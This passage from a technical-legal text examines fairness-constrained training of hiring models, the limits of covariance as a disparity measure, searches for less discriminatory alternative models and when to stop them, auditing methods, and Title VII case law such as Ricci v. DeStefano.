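To test the performance floor, the researchers raised $\gamma$ until the two groups had equal selection rates in training. Accuracy fell and the impact ratio rose as $\gamma$ increased. They plotted these results without printing the values, with $\gamma$ marked from 0.1 to 10 for Adult and from 0.1 to 100 for Bank. A $\gamma$ of 0.1 already allows 10% more loss, so the plots are of little use to an employer considering an allowance of 1% or 5%.

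The printed figures come from related models that use the protected attribute when making decisions, which an employer generally couldn't do. On the Adult data, a model with separate cutoffs for men and women reduced the gap in selection rates to one percentage point with an accuracy of 82.8%. The unconstrained classifier was 1.8 points more accurate, a difference equal to about a fifth of its accuracy advantage over rejecting everyone. On the Bank data, a covariance-limited model reduced the gap to one point with an accuracy of 90.8%.

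The researchers also created synthetic data for 4,000 people, half of them with favourable labels, so that they could control how strongly group membership correlated with the label. Here they limited the covariance instead of capping the loss, but for logistic regression both approaches give the same trade-off curve.

| Link between group and label | Covariance limit | Accuracy | Selection rates | Impact ratio |
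|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | None | 87% | 33% and 74% | 0.45 |
| Weaker | Loose | 82% | 44% and 62% | 0.71 |
| Weaker | Tight | 74% | 50% and 51% | 0.98 |
| Stronger | None | 87% | 21% and 87% | 0.24 |
| Stronger | Loose | 71% | 38% and 62% | 0.61 |
| Stronger | Tight | 60% | 47% and 46% | 0.98 |

Making selection rates nearly equal lowered accuracy by 13 points when the link was weaker and by 27 points when it was stronger, which left the second model only ten points more accurate than a coin toss. An employer whose labels differ sharply between groups should therefore expect a performance floor to leave substantial disparity, and should first ask why the labels differ.

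With a ceiling on total loss, the models trained on real data became fairer by changing decisions in both groups. On the Adult data, they rejected some men the unconstrained classifier had selected and selected more women. On the Bank data, they rejected some younger and older clients and selected more of those aged 25 to 60. The version with per-person ceilings couldn't reject the people those ceilings protected, so it selected more people from both groups and was less accurate at the same level of disparity.

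The Bank result is odd because the models with a disparity limit had rejected younger and older clients without selecting more of the others. In theory, a limit on disparity and a ceiling on loss produce the same model if they reach the same covariance. The difference may come from ceilings so high that models can reach zero covariance with losses below the ceiling. Many models can then have zero covariance, and the solver can return any of them, including ones that needlessly select more people. A builder can prevent this by solving again for the lowest loss among the models with zero covariance.

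The researchers compared the version that limits disparity with three existing methods. It did about as well as a logistic regression with a fairness penalty, which used the protected attribute at decision time. Preferential sampling, which duplicates or moves training records to balance the groups, did worst and never reached a ratio of 0.80. Separate cutoffs for each group did best. The researchers compared the performance floor only with its per-person version.

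In these experiments the covariance was a good stand-in for disparity. The two fell together, and the training results held up in testing. Selection rates were harder to equalise by race than by sex, because the "Other" category had only 353 people and the model never fully equalised its rate. Neither dataset is about hiring, though, and a high income doesn't measure how well someone does a job.

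### When lower covariance doesn't mean less disparity

Setting $\gamma$ to zero usually leaves a logistic regression unchanged, and it can't reduce the covariance even when several sets of weights tie for the lowest loss. If two tied sets gave someone in the training records different scores, their average would have a lower loss, because the loss is strictly convex in each person's score. All the tied sets therefore give the same scores on the training records, and so have the same covariance.

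The covariance can also fall without any change in who is selected. Halving every weight, including the intercept, halves the covariance and raises the loss but does not change the ranking of applicants. The optimisation can therefore use up the whole permitted increase in loss this way without reducing the disparity in selection.

The warehouse's records show how much the optimisation can reduce the disparity. The success rate was 90% for workers with an unbroken work history and 84% for those without one. Suppose half of the 1,000 workers are women, and 65% of the men and 35% of the women had an unbroken history. If work history is the sole input, the optimisation can only shrink its weight.

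| Loss allowance | Weight on work history | Covariance | Who gets the 78 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.040 | 48 men, 30 women |
| 0.26% | 0.27 | 0.020 | 48 men, 30 women |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.001 | 48 men, 30 women |
| 1.1% | 0 | 0 | 39 of each on average, by lot |

With an allowance of 1%, the covariance falls by more than 95%, but the warehouse still hires exactly the same people. Raising the allowance to 1.1% makes the decision random. A builder who reported only the covariance would describe the third model as almost free of disparity, although its impact ratio is still 0.625. Dividing the covariance by the spread of the scores would prevent this, but it would make the optimisation problem non-convex.

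Two groups can have the same average score but very different selection rates. Suppose nine out of ten men score 1 and the tenth scores −9, while nine out of ten women score −1 and the tenth scores 9. Both groups average zero, so the covariance between sex and score is zero, but a cutoff of zero selects 90% of the men and 10% of the women. A less extreme case can easily arise when an employer selects only the highest-scoring applicants. If both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same average, but the standard deviation of men's scores is 20% larger, a cutoff that 5% of women reach will select 8.5% of men, giving an impact ratio of 0.59.

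Finally, a model can reach parity by rejecting more of the favoured group, as the models with a disparity limit did on the Bank data. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues similarly found that existing fairness methods for image classifiers narrowed the gap in performance between groups by making the classifier worse for every group (*Leveling down in computer vision*, 2022). An employer with a fixed number of places is partly protected from this, because every man it turns away makes room for someone else. An employer with a pass mark should require that the total number of people who pass doesn't fall.

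### How loose the covariance can be

Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, tested how often these problems occur in practice. A relaxation is an easier condition used in place of the real one, such as the covariance in place of the gap in selection rates. They point out that the covariance ignores the intercept. Adding the same number to everyone's score changes who clears a fixed cutoff, but it raises both groups' averages equally and leaves the covariance unchanged. In hiring, the number of vacancies often sets the cutoff, so the same covariance can occur with many different impact ratios.

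They trained models on six datasets and required the covariance to be zero in training. Some models were linear, and others could draw curved boundaries by comparing each person with up to 1,000 examples from the training data. The results below are for people who weren't in the training data. Each pair of figures gives the unconstrained model's result first, then the constrained model's.

| Data and model | Gap in average scores | Gap in selection rates | Error rate |
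|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, curved | 0.52, then 0.02 | 21 points, then 20 | 18%, then 18% |
| Celebrity photos, linear | 0.51, then 0.02 | 25 points, then 21 | 16%, then 16% |
| Dutch census, curved | 0.50, then 0.07 | 16 points, then 13 | 19%, then 20% |
| Dutch census, linear | 0.59, then 0.03 | 17 points, then 3 | 19%, then 23% |
| Adult, linear | 0.86, then 0.00 | 25 points, then 0 | 19%, then 24% |

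In the first three rows, the gap in average scores almost disappeared, but the error rates and the gap in selection rates barely changed. This is a reason to suspect any model that seems to remove disparity without increasing error. Lohaus and colleagues explain that a flexible model can equalise the averages by greatly changing the scores of a few selected people, which affects too few decisions to equalise the selection rates.

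The linear models did better on the Dutch data, but with a real loss of accuracy. On the Adult data, the linear model reached parity by predicting a low income for almost everyone, which is the extreme form of levelling down. Lohaus and colleagues used fewer inputs than Zafar and colleagues and required exact parity, so the two sets of Adult results aren't directly comparable.

The covariance method improved greatly when model settings were chosen for low measured disparity from among those with at least 90% of the best accuracy. It still failed for the linear model on the celebrity photos. Much of the improvement came from picking simpler models, so it is hard to tell how much the constraint itself contributed.

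SearchFair adds a signed penalty to the loss. A small penalty leaves one group favoured, and a large one favours the other. Under fairly mild conditions, the gap in selection rates provably changes smoothly as the penalty grows, so some penalty in between must give equal rates. SearchFair finds it by repeatedly halving the range of penalties and measuring the actual gap each time. On the celebrity photos, it reduced the gap to one or two points, with error rates of 17% to 19%. SearchFair aims for parity, but an employer with a performance floor could stop increasing the penalty when the model's performance falls to the floor.

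### Later training methods

Researchers have since extended constrained training beyond logistic regression. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) turns the problem into a series of ordinary training problems. A standard training program fits a model, then the method checks which group is still at a disadvantage, changes how much each record counts, and trains again. The method works with any kind of classifier and has mathematical guarantees. One of its two versions returns a mixture of models and picks one at random for each decision, so two applicants with identical records could get different answers. An employer would find that hard to defend and would probably prefer the other version, which tries a range of penalties and returns a single model.

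The usual approach for neural networks is to add a penalty for breaking a constraint and raise it while the model keeps breaking the constraint. *Lagrangian Duality for Constrained Deep Learning* (2020) applies this method to the Adult, Bank and Default datasets. Disparity fell early in training, and on the Bank data it fell considerably with little loss of accuracy. *FairGrad* (2022) uses similar penalties to set the weight of each group's records at every training step.

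*FairGrad* lets the builder set a tolerance for disparity, and gives the four-fifths rule as an example of a tolerance set by law. The rule is only a guideline. It also limits the ratio between selection rates, so a fixed tolerance for the gap between them can't represent it. The rule allows a gap of six percentage points when the higher rate is 30%, but only one point when the higher rate is 5%.

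A builder can apply the same idea to a performance floor by penalising loss above the ceiling:

$$\min_\theta\; |C(\theta)|+\lambda\,\max\{0,\;L(\theta)-(1+\gamma)L(\theta^*)\},$$

raising $\lambda$ after each round in which the loss is still too high. With a neural network, though, $L(\theta^*)$ is only the lowest loss the builder happened to find. Two training runs with different random starts can differ by as much as a small allowance, and a carelessly trained baseline makes the floor easier to meet. The builder should train the baseline several times and use the best result.

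Many employers keep applicant data in tables, and boosted trees often work well on such data. A boosted tree model adds up hundreds of small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it. Perpetual's *Fairness-Aware Classification with FairClassifier*, a guide to one such program, describes adding a penalty for unequal selection rates to the corrections that each new tree learns. If the penalty were the covariance, it would push every score in the favoured group down by a fixed amount at each round and every score in the other group up. The trees could make these shifts only to the extent that their inputs distinguish the groups. FairGBM, another method for boosted trees, equalises error rates instead, which is less useful for the first step of a disparate impact case.

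*FairML* (2024), a package for the Julia programming language, still gives the constraint directly to a solver, as Zafar and colleagues did. It also handles clustered records, which could help an employer whose supervisors rate staff by different standards. Seldonian ML, a toolkit from the University of Massachusetts, constrains the ratio of selection rates itself. It sets aside part of the data for a final test and returns no model unless the test shows with high confidence that the constraint holds. A model that passes is more useful to an employer than one that satisfies the constraint only in training.

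Khatti and colleagues (2025) go back to the weakness in the covariance. A score has no upper or lower limit, so one person's score can offset many others'. They replace each score with a value between 0 and 1 that rises steeply near the cutoff, such as

$$\phi(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10s}},$$

and limit the difference between the two groups' averages of $\phi$. A score of 0.3 becomes 0.95 and a score of 3 becomes almost exactly 1, so an extreme score counts for hardly more than a moderate one. If everyone's value is within 0.05 of 0 or 1, and the averages differ by at most 0.02, the selection rates can differ by no more than about seven points. The covariance offers no such guarantee.

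The condition about everyone's value is essential. If the optimisation shrinks all the weights, the scores move towards the cutoff, the values move towards one half, and the measured gap disappears while the decisions stay the same. A steeper curve makes this harder, and Khatti and colleagues got better results with steeper curves. They also found that a strict limit on disparity could reduce accuracy much less than a penalty strong enough to achieve the same reduction in disparity. But their optimisation problem isn't convex, so the solver may miss the best model, and an employer that uses this method can no longer claim to have found the least disparity possible, even on the training data.

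Some recent work adjusts a finished model instead of retraining it. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) covers models that predict quantities and uses a causal definition of fairness. It proves that the best compromise is a weighted average of the most accurate predictor and the best fair one. If the builder allows a quarter of the original unfairness to remain, each predictor gets half the weight.

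These later methods mostly limit or penalise disparity, so an employer can't enter a performance floor and get back the fairest model above it. A builder can still use them by training models under a range of limits, discarding those below the floor, and choosing the one with the best impact ratio on held-out records. This takes more computing than solving a single convex problem, but the builder compares models by whom they would select and how well those people would do the job.

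## Searching for better models and deciding when to stop

An employer can set a performance floor and use a solver to find the lowest covariance possible with one kind of model, one set of inputs and one set of training records. A plaintiff can propose an alternative that changes any of these. To find out whether a better model exists, the employer has to train many models and compare them. Since it could always train another, it also needs a good reason to stop.

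### Why equally accurate models differ

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of each would do it well. One model selects all 50 capable men, 10 other men and 40 of the capable women. A second model selects 45 capable applicants and 5 others from each sex. Each model selects 100 people and is wrong about 20 of the 200 applicants, so both are 90% accurate. But the first has an impact ratio of 0.67 and the second has a ratio of 1.

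This is known as model multiplicity, and an employer that checks only accuracy won't notice it. The statistician Leo Breiman called it the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

Much of the variation comes from arbitrary steps in training. A random forest combines many decision trees, each built partly at random, so changing the random seed (the number that starts the computer's random choices) produces a different forest. Logistic regression has only one best solution for a given set of records, so a new seed changes nothing. A builder can instead retrain it on a different random sample of the records. The builder also chooses the inputs, as well as settings such as tree depth. Black and colleagues point out that each of these choices rules out some models.

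Samad and colleagues distinguish a vertical search, which tunes one kind of model, from a horizontal search, which compares different kinds. They suggest the horizontal search for organisations with few resources, because a developer can do it early and cheaply.

### How much disparity a search can remove

Hays and colleagues compared both sources of variation on three datasets: the Adult income data, census data on who is employed in Alabama, and New York mortgage applications. They drew 45 samples of 3,000 people from each dataset and trained 5,000 models of each kind on every sample. The table shows the average gap in selection rates between white people and everyone else, the standard deviation of that gap across models, and the average accuracy.

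| Data | Logistic regression | Random forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 9.8 ± 1.0 points, 82.4% accurate | 6.0 ± 1.3 points, 81.8% | 10.9 ± 1.3 points, 82.1% |
| Employment | 7.3 ± 1.5 points, 78.0% | 3.2 ± 1.4 points, 81.0% | 6.3 ± 1.3 points, 80.8% |
| Mortgages | 30.0 ± 2.1 points, 73.4% | 19.2 ± 5.2 points, 74.8% | 19.4 ± 1.3 points, 78.0% |

Changing the kind of model often made more difference than retraining. On the mortgage data, boosted trees had a gap more than ten points smaller than logistic regression's and were nearly five points more accurate. No kind of model is reliably the fairest, though. Random forests had the smallest gaps here but the largest disparity of the three kinds that Laufer and colleagues tried on the Adult dataset.

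Laufer and colleagues also tested a simple search. They trained 100 versions of a model, picked the one with the smallest gap on one set of held-out records, and evaluated that model on another set. The table compares the chosen model with the average of the 100. Utility is the model's selection rate among people with good labels, minus a weighted selection rate among people with bad labels.

| Data and search | Change in gap | Change in utility | How often the chosen model had the smallest gap on new data |
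|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, decision tree, new samples | −4.5 points | −0.011 | 73% |
| Adult, logistic regression, new samples | −1.7 points | −0.019 | 64% |
| Adult, random forest, new seeds | −0.6 points | +0.013 | 30% |
| Adult, random forest, new samples | −1.0 points | +0.012 | 37% |
| German Credit, all four searches | −1.4 to +0.2 points | −0.006 to +0.003 | 0.4% to 1.8% |

The reductions on Adult were real but mostly small, and only the random forests improved on both measures. On German Credit, a much smaller dataset with little initial disparity, none of the changes in the gap was statistically significant. The search found the model with the smallest gap about as often as picking one of the 100 models at random would, which is 1% of the time.

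Better inputs can achieve more than retraining the same model with new seeds. In the earlier example with two tests, adding a third test more than doubled the impact ratio without reducing validity. An employer should therefore try new inputs and different kinds of model before doing much retraining.

According to *The Fair Lending Model*, a few lenders already develop thousands of candidate models with different designs and choose the fairest one whose performance is within 1–2% of the best. *Algorithmic UDAP* describes another tolerance, under which an alternative may be less accurate than the current model if it still beats an earlier version of the lender's system. A plaintiff could use the same argument in a hiring case, because an employer that relied on last year's model would struggle to explain why an alternative that beats it doesn't serve the employer's legitimate interest.

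### The range of near-optimal models

Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, search the near-optimal models directly instead of sampling them. Given an existing model $\tilde f$, they solve

$$\min_f\ \text{disparity}(f)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L(f)\le(1+\gamma)\,L(\tilde f),$$

and then solve it again for the maximum. The constraint is the familiar performance floor, but the method works with many kinds of model and measures of disparity. An auditor needs to know only the existing model's average loss to set the floor. Solving for both the minimum and the maximum shows where the existing model falls in the range of what was possible.

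They applied this to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending, using data from Broward County, Florida. Their alternatives were logistic regressions based only on age and number of prior offences, with a training loss within 1% of COMPAS's. COMPAS's average score was 0.194 higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. Among the alternatives, this difference ranged from −0.060 to 0.120, so all of them had less disparity than COMPAS. A hiring model with more disparity than every alternative that performs about as well would be hard to defend as necessary.

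The alternatives couldn't remove every disparity. Among people who did not reoffend, the racial difference in average scores was 0.174 under COMPAS and at least 0.044 under every alternative.

The method returns a random mixture of models, which the researchers reduce to at most two models. In *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) object that a lender couldn't use such a mixture, because a rejected applicant could reapply until the other model approved the loan. An employer would have the same problem.

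Coston and colleagues also estimate the missing labels of rejected applicants from selected people with similar features. In a partly simulated test based on 7,414 loan applications to an Australian bank, checking models only on funded applicants understated the disparities. Coston and colleagues assume that past selection depended only on recorded features, which would be wrong if recruiters had relied on unrecorded interview impressions.

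### Finding an alternative or ruling one out

A random search can miss a model with less disparity even when one exists, so Gillis and colleagues use an exact method for linear models. It searches until it either finds a model with less disparity or proves that no linear model has less. The method counts actual decisions instead of using a smooth stand-in such as the covariance. This takes more computing, but a search that uses a stand-in can miss an alternative that exists.

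Business necessity can be represented by two limits on the search. An alternative may not reject a larger share of the people who would repay, or accept a larger share of those who would default, than the current model does. A limit on accuracy alone would allow a model to make fewer errors of one kind and more of the other, even if the other is more harmful. A lender who earns $100 in interest on a $1,000 loan, and loses the full $1,000 in a default, loses ten times as much from a default as it gains from a repayment. It should therefore lend only when the chance of repayment is at least 1,000/1,100, or 91%. An employer's two errors, rejecting good workers and hiring poor ones, also rarely do equal harm.

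Gillis and colleagues found less discriminatory alternatives in real consumer finance data. Their method can rule out an alternative only among linear models that use the same inputs and records. It also works better with short lists of inputs than with résumé text or interview recordings.

Laufer and colleagues ask a more general question: when do differences between groups make some disparity unavoidable? Measure utility as the share of qualified people selected minus $\lambda$ times the share of unqualified people selected. They prove that an alternative with no disparity and at least the same utility exists if the current model's utility is no higher than

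$$U^*=1-\min\left\{\frac{n_1}{n_+},\ \frac{\lambda n_2}{n_-}\right\}(b_1-b_2),$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the groups, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the shares of each group who are qualified ($b_1$ being the higher), and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the total numbers of qualified and unqualified people.

In the earlier lifting example, 80 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women could lift the crates. With $\lambda=1$, $U^*$ is $1-(100/130)\times0.3$, or about 0.77. A model that selects 85% of the people who can lift and 10% of those who can't has a utility of 0.75, which is below $U^*$, so the difference in lifting ability doesn't make any disparity necessary at that utility. But the proof relies on knowing who can lift, so it doesn't show that a builder could train the alternative from the available inputs.

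Laufer and colleagues also prove that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every large case quickly. This gives an employer only a weak defence, because the same paper proves that a firm with full information about the population could efficiently get as close to the best model as it liked. If a plaintiff has to show a noticeable improvement, a firm whose model is already very close to the best one faces little risk from such a claim.

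With limited data, a court also needs to know whether an apparent alternative is due to chance. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) provides a statistical test that assumes no less discriminatory alternative exists unless the data give strong enough evidence otherwise. This fits Title VII, where the plaintiff must prove the alternative, but an employer couldn't treat an inconclusive result as proof that no alternative exists.

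### Gains that disappear on new data

A plaintiff with the employer's records can almost always produce a model that looks better on those records. Laufer and colleagues give the example of a rule that selects everyone with a good label in the old data and everyone who has applied since. This rule is perfectly accurate on the old records and has no disparity among the new applicants, but it is useless for hiring. Very flexible models can do something similar by memorising their training data.

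Laufer and colleagues would judge an alternative by how well it should perform in future. A court can compare two models of the same kind by measuring them on the same representative data. If the employer uses logistic regression because it has few records and the plaintiff offers a large neural network, the court also has to ask whether the network has merely memorised those records. Laufer and colleagues favour a standard of reasonableness because a court has no held-out data to check this. A judge could get some by asking the plaintiff to commit to a model and then comparing selection rates on the next few months' applicants, though evidence of how well those hired do the job would take longer.

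Suppose two models look identical during development, the employer picks one at random, and applicants' data later show that the other has less disparity. Laufer and colleagues argue that a court should use only the data available before launch to decide whether the employer did something wrong. When the court decides what the employer must do from now on, it would make better predictions with all the data.

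### A rule for stopping the search

Critics complain that these searches have no natural end. Hays and colleagues quote a financial services blog's objection that "no constraints or limits on this search have been proposed". They respond by treating the search as an optimal stopping problem, in which someone pays for each try and must decide when another is no longer worth its cost.

The firm fixes a random training procedure, discards any model below the performance floor, and keeps the model with the smallest gap in selection rates. If that gap is $u$, the expected gain from training one more model is

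$$g(u)=p(u)\,\mu(u),$$

where $p(u)$ is the chance that the next model has a smaller gap and $\mu(u)$ is the average improvement if it does. The firm should stop once $g(u)$ is no more than $r=c/b$, the cost of a model divided by the value of removing one unit of disparity. (Hays and colleagues write $r$ as $\gamma$.)

The firm knows neither $p$ nor $\mu$, so the method uses upper limits for both. After $t$ models, the next one has on average a 1 in $t+1$ chance of being the best so far. The firm may have been unlucky, however, so the method uses a higher figure,

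$$\bar p_t=1-\left(\frac{t-1}{\delta}+1\right)^{-1/(t-1)}\quad\text{for } t\ge2.$$

With probability $1-\delta$, this limit holds at every point in the search, so the firm can look at the results after each model before deciding whether to continue. The limit for $\mu$ is simply $u$, because the gap can't fall below zero. With $\delta=0.05$ and a smallest gap of ten points, the limits are:

| Models trained | Chance that the next is better | Expected gain from the next |
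|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 4.4 points |
| 100 | 7.4% | 0.74 points |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.10 points |

When the last figure falls to $r$, the firm can certify to a court, with 95% confidence, that another model from the same procedure would on average remove no more than $r$. An employer that stopped after ten models could certify very little.

The rule is extremely cautious. Suppose each model costs $50 and the employer values each point of disparity removed at $500. The employer should stop when the next model would remove less than a tenth of a point, which it can certify after just under 1,000 models. By then it has spent about $49,000, although removing the whole ten-point gap would be worth only $5,000 to it. The rule is this cautious because it allows for the possibility that any better model would have no disparity at all. If the employer can assume that models with very small gaps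 are at least as rare as those with slightly larger ones, the limit on $\mu$ halves and about 450 models are enough.

Retraining often costs much less than $50, which makes the caution less expensive. Hays and colleagues trained about four million small models and estimated that renting the computers would cost $165.

The certificate covers only the procedure the firm fixed in advance. That procedure can include a random choice among model types and settings, which widens the search. But if a developer looks at the first fifty models and changes the inputs in response, the later models no longer come from the same procedure, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

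The guarantee also needs a condition when the firm measures disparity on limited data. A very small measured gap is usually partly due to chance, so the true gap tends to be larger. The proof works if the difference between the true and measured gaps doesn't shrink as the search continues, because the true gap then falls by no more than the measured one. The paper's formula for this condition has the inequality reversed, so the proof doesn't follow from it as printed.

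To test the rule, Hays and colleagues treated each full dataset as the whole population, so that they knew the true gaps. After about 60 models, the true gain from training another had fallen to hundredths of a percentage point, and in several cases it was tiny after fewer than ten. The rule generally stopped tens of models too late, and even later for logistic regression and the mortgage data. Models trained on larger datasets would probably vary less, so retraining would help less.

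When the method used the true gaps, its limits failed fewer than ten times in all, out of 225,000 simulated searches for each dataset and kind of model. With gaps measured on limited data, the limits should have failed in at most 5% of searches. They never failed on the mortgage data, but on the employment data they failed in 16% to 38% of searches, and in up to 48% when the researchers added a fairness constraint to training. Hays and colleagues blame the failures on how they built the simulation and expect the condition to hold in practice. But they checked the condition with its inequality reversed, so the check offers little reassurance. An employer can use the rule to decide when retraining has stopped helping, but should be wary of presenting the certificate as a 95% guarantee.

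### What an outside auditor can estimate

A plaintiff can rarely run such a search, partly because an employer or vendor may withhold its model and data as trade secrets. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* offers a way to estimate the trade-off curve for a large model by training only small ones.

The method relies on a formula for the lowest loss at each level of disparity $d$. In simplified form, it is

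$$L(d)=h(d)+A\left(N^{-\alpha}+D^{-\beta}\right),$$

where $N$ is the size of the model and $D$ is the number of training records. The function $h$ gives the shape of the curve, which stays the same for a given job. Larger models and more data only move the curve down.

The plaintiff needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the employer's $N$ and $D$. An expert trains small models with different penalties for disparity, plots their losses and disparities, and fits the formula to the lowest points. The expert then puts the employer's $N$ and $D$ into the fitted formula to get the curve for models as large as the employer's. The formula has seven unknown constants, so seven good models could be enough, though more would be better.

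In the earlier depot example, the curve was $0.50+2(0.20-d)^2$. Suppose an expert finds this curve with small models and calculates that models of the employer's size would have a loss 0.03 lower at each disparity. If the employer's model has a loss of 0.50 and a disparity of 0.20, the lower curve implies that a model with the same loss could have a disparity of about 0.08.

The evidence for the method is thin. The researchers tested it only on synthetic data, with 10,000 people and 20 inputs, and varied the size of the model but not the amount of data. The formula matched the results well, but several sets of constants fitted the same points, and the method gives no margin of error. They call it conservative because there may be better models than the ones an expert finds. They also suggest choosing a curve that lies entirely below the observed points, which would favour the plaintiff.

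An employer could also object that the method measures disparity as a difference in average predicted probabilities, which has the same weakness as the covariance. Another objection is that the theory assumes the other inputs are unrelated to group membership. Under that assumption, a model that ignored the protected attribute would have no disparity, so the curve describes models that use the attribute, and employers generally can't use it.

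A court may therefore want to see an actual alternative model. The researchers accept that the estimate might not be enough to win at the third step, but suggest it could help persuade a judge to order the employer to hand over its model or more data, which may be the estimate's most realistic use. In a case like *Mobley*, where the vendor's bias tests are privileged, an independent estimate could give the plaintiffs something specific to ask for.

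### Arbitrary decisions and self-serving choices

Model multiplicity also means that an applicant's result can depend on luck. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a field experiment in college admissions that randomly assigned which of two equally accurate models supplied the score a reviewer saw, to test whether the choice of model affected the decision. When an employer applies a cutoff automatically, no person reviews the score before the decision is made.

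This arbitrariness exists even without a search, because an employer that trains only one model has also chosen it by chance. Choosing the model with the least disparity gives the employer a reason, though that reason is unlikely to satisfy a rejected applicant whom most of the other models would have selected. When the best models give different results for an applicant, the employer could assess that person further, for example with the warehouse's picking trial.

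A firm can also search for a model that suits its own interests. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) describes how a vendor facing a fairness audit could try many reasonable, equally accurate designs and present the one that gives the result it wants. It could, for example, choose the model that happens to do best on the auditor's test data. An auditor who sees only the final model cannot tell how many others the vendor tried.

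### The record of the search

A complete record of the search helps to answer that suspicion. It is also evidence that the employer looked for alternatives in good faith, whether or not the law required a search. *The Fair Lending Model*, which draws on 35 interviews, found that even lenders with decades of experience search in very different ways, so an employer can't rely on a standard practice.

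| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The kinds of model, inputs and settings tried, and why the search left out others | A plaintiff may propose something the employer never considered |
| The records used for training, choosing and final testing | Results on reused data look better than they should |
| The performance floor, the reasons for it and the date the employer set it | A floor chosen after seeing the results may look like an excuse |
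| Every model's performance and selection rates by group, including rejected models | A list of only the best results hides how the employer chose them |
| The rule for stopping and the results when the search ended | The employer can show that further retraining would have achieved little |
| Who chose the final model, and why they rejected any with less disparity | The reasons are more convincing if someone wrote them down at the time |

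However, this record may contain the alternative a plaintiff needs. If the employer rejected a model with less disparity because it performed slightly worse, the employer should record the difference in performance, its margin of error and what that difference would cost the business.

Some rejected models will look better only in hindsight. In Laufer and colleagues' random forest searches on the Adult dataset, one of the rejected models had less disparity on new data than the chosen one about two-thirds of the time, even though the search had reduced disparity on average. They conclude that it may be unwise to punish firms for considering and rejecting such models. The EEOC's withdrawn guidance on hiring algorithms was stricter on this point.

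The record should therefore show what the employer knew when it chose its model. That record protects the employer only until the employer learns more. If it keeps the rejected models and tests them on each new group of applicants, it may find that one of them now performs as well as the one in use, with less disparity. Continuing to use the old model after that would look much more like refusing to adopt an alternative.

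## Whether using race or sex in training is itself unlawful

Reducing a disparity requires knowing which group each applicant belongs to. An employer that uses this information to change whom it hires risks a disparate-treatment suit from the applicants who lose out, and business necessity is no defence to that claim. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) that men and white applicants can bring such a claim on the same terms as anyone else.

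Builders use data on race and sex to measure a model's selection rates, to choose between finished models, to constrain a model's training, and to adjust scores or set separate cutoffs when deciding on applicants. Measuring carries the least legal risk and adjusting scores carries the most. Lawyers disagree mainly about using the data to choose or train models.

### Separate cutoffs and adjusted scores

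In the 1980s the federal employment service converted applicants' scores on an aptitude test into percentiles within their own group (Black, Hispanic or other). It did so to keep the test from harming minority applicants' job prospects, according to the National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*. If one group's average is a standard deviation below another's, a raw score equal to the higher average is at the 50th percentile in the higher-scoring group and the 84th in the other. An employer that saw only the percentiles would think two applicants with the same raw score had performed very differently.

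In 1991 Congress made it unlawful for an employer selecting people for jobs or promotions to adjust scores on employment related tests, use different cutoffs, "or otherwise alter the results" on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin (U.S. Code section 2000e-2(l), 2011). The ban has no exception for employers trying to reduce a disparity.

If the warehouse's model counts as a test, requiring three points from men and two from women would break this rule. Kim, a law professor, argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), a defence of many group-conscious methods, that a model that scores résumé data may not count as a test, because it doesn't measure how applicants perform a task. But requiring more points from men is disparate treatment even if the model isn't a test.

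Kim defends some uses of race at decision time. A feature may predict success well in one group and badly in another, so a model that knows each person's group can be more accurate for both. In the warehouse, a career break might predict missed targets for men but not for women. A model that knew applicants' sex could then count breaks only against men. But a rejected man could point out that a woman with the same record would have passed. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court said the test for causation is to change one thing at a time and see whether the outcome changes. Kim replies that the Court devised this test for human decisions, and that the right question for a model is what would have happened if its designer had ignored race. An employer would be unwise to rely on that reply until a court accepts it.

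Section 2000e-2(j) provides that nothing in Title VII requires an employer to give any group preferential treatment because of an imbalance in its workforce. A plaintiff therefore can't use Title VII to demand proportional hiring, but this section doesn't forbid preferences. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a voluntary affirmative action plan partly because Congress had written "require" in this section, not "require or permit". The Office of Legal Counsel suggests that later decisions may have fatally undercut *Weber*.

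### Ricci v. DeStefano

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) is the leading case on discarding a selection method because of its racial results. In New Haven, Connecticut, 118 firefighters took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. Black and Hispanic candidates passed at most a little over half as often as white candidates. All ten candidates who scored high enough to be considered for the eight vacant lieutenant posts were white. Of the nine in line for captain, seven were white and two were Hispanic. After a bitter public debate in which both sides threatened to sue, the city threw out the results. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter then sued the city.

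The justices ruled five to four for the firefighters. The city had rejected the results because of the race of the people who did well. That was disparate treatment unless the city had "a strong basis in evidence" for believing that keeping the results would make it liable for disparate impact. The pass rates broke the four-fifths rule, but that wasn't enough, because the city would have been liable only if the exams were not job related or if it had refused an equally valid alternative with less impact. The Court found no strong evidence of either. Ogletree (2009), a law firm, quotes the Court's conclusion that "fear of litigation alone" could not justify relying on race.

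One alternative the city proposed was to change the exam's weights from 60% written and 40% oral to 30% written and 70% oral, which would have put three Black candidates in line for promotion. The Court saw no evidence that the new weighting was equally valid, and added that changing the weights could well have violated the ban on altering test scores by race. This remark is a concern for anyone using constrained training, which also changes weights to change how many people in each group pass.

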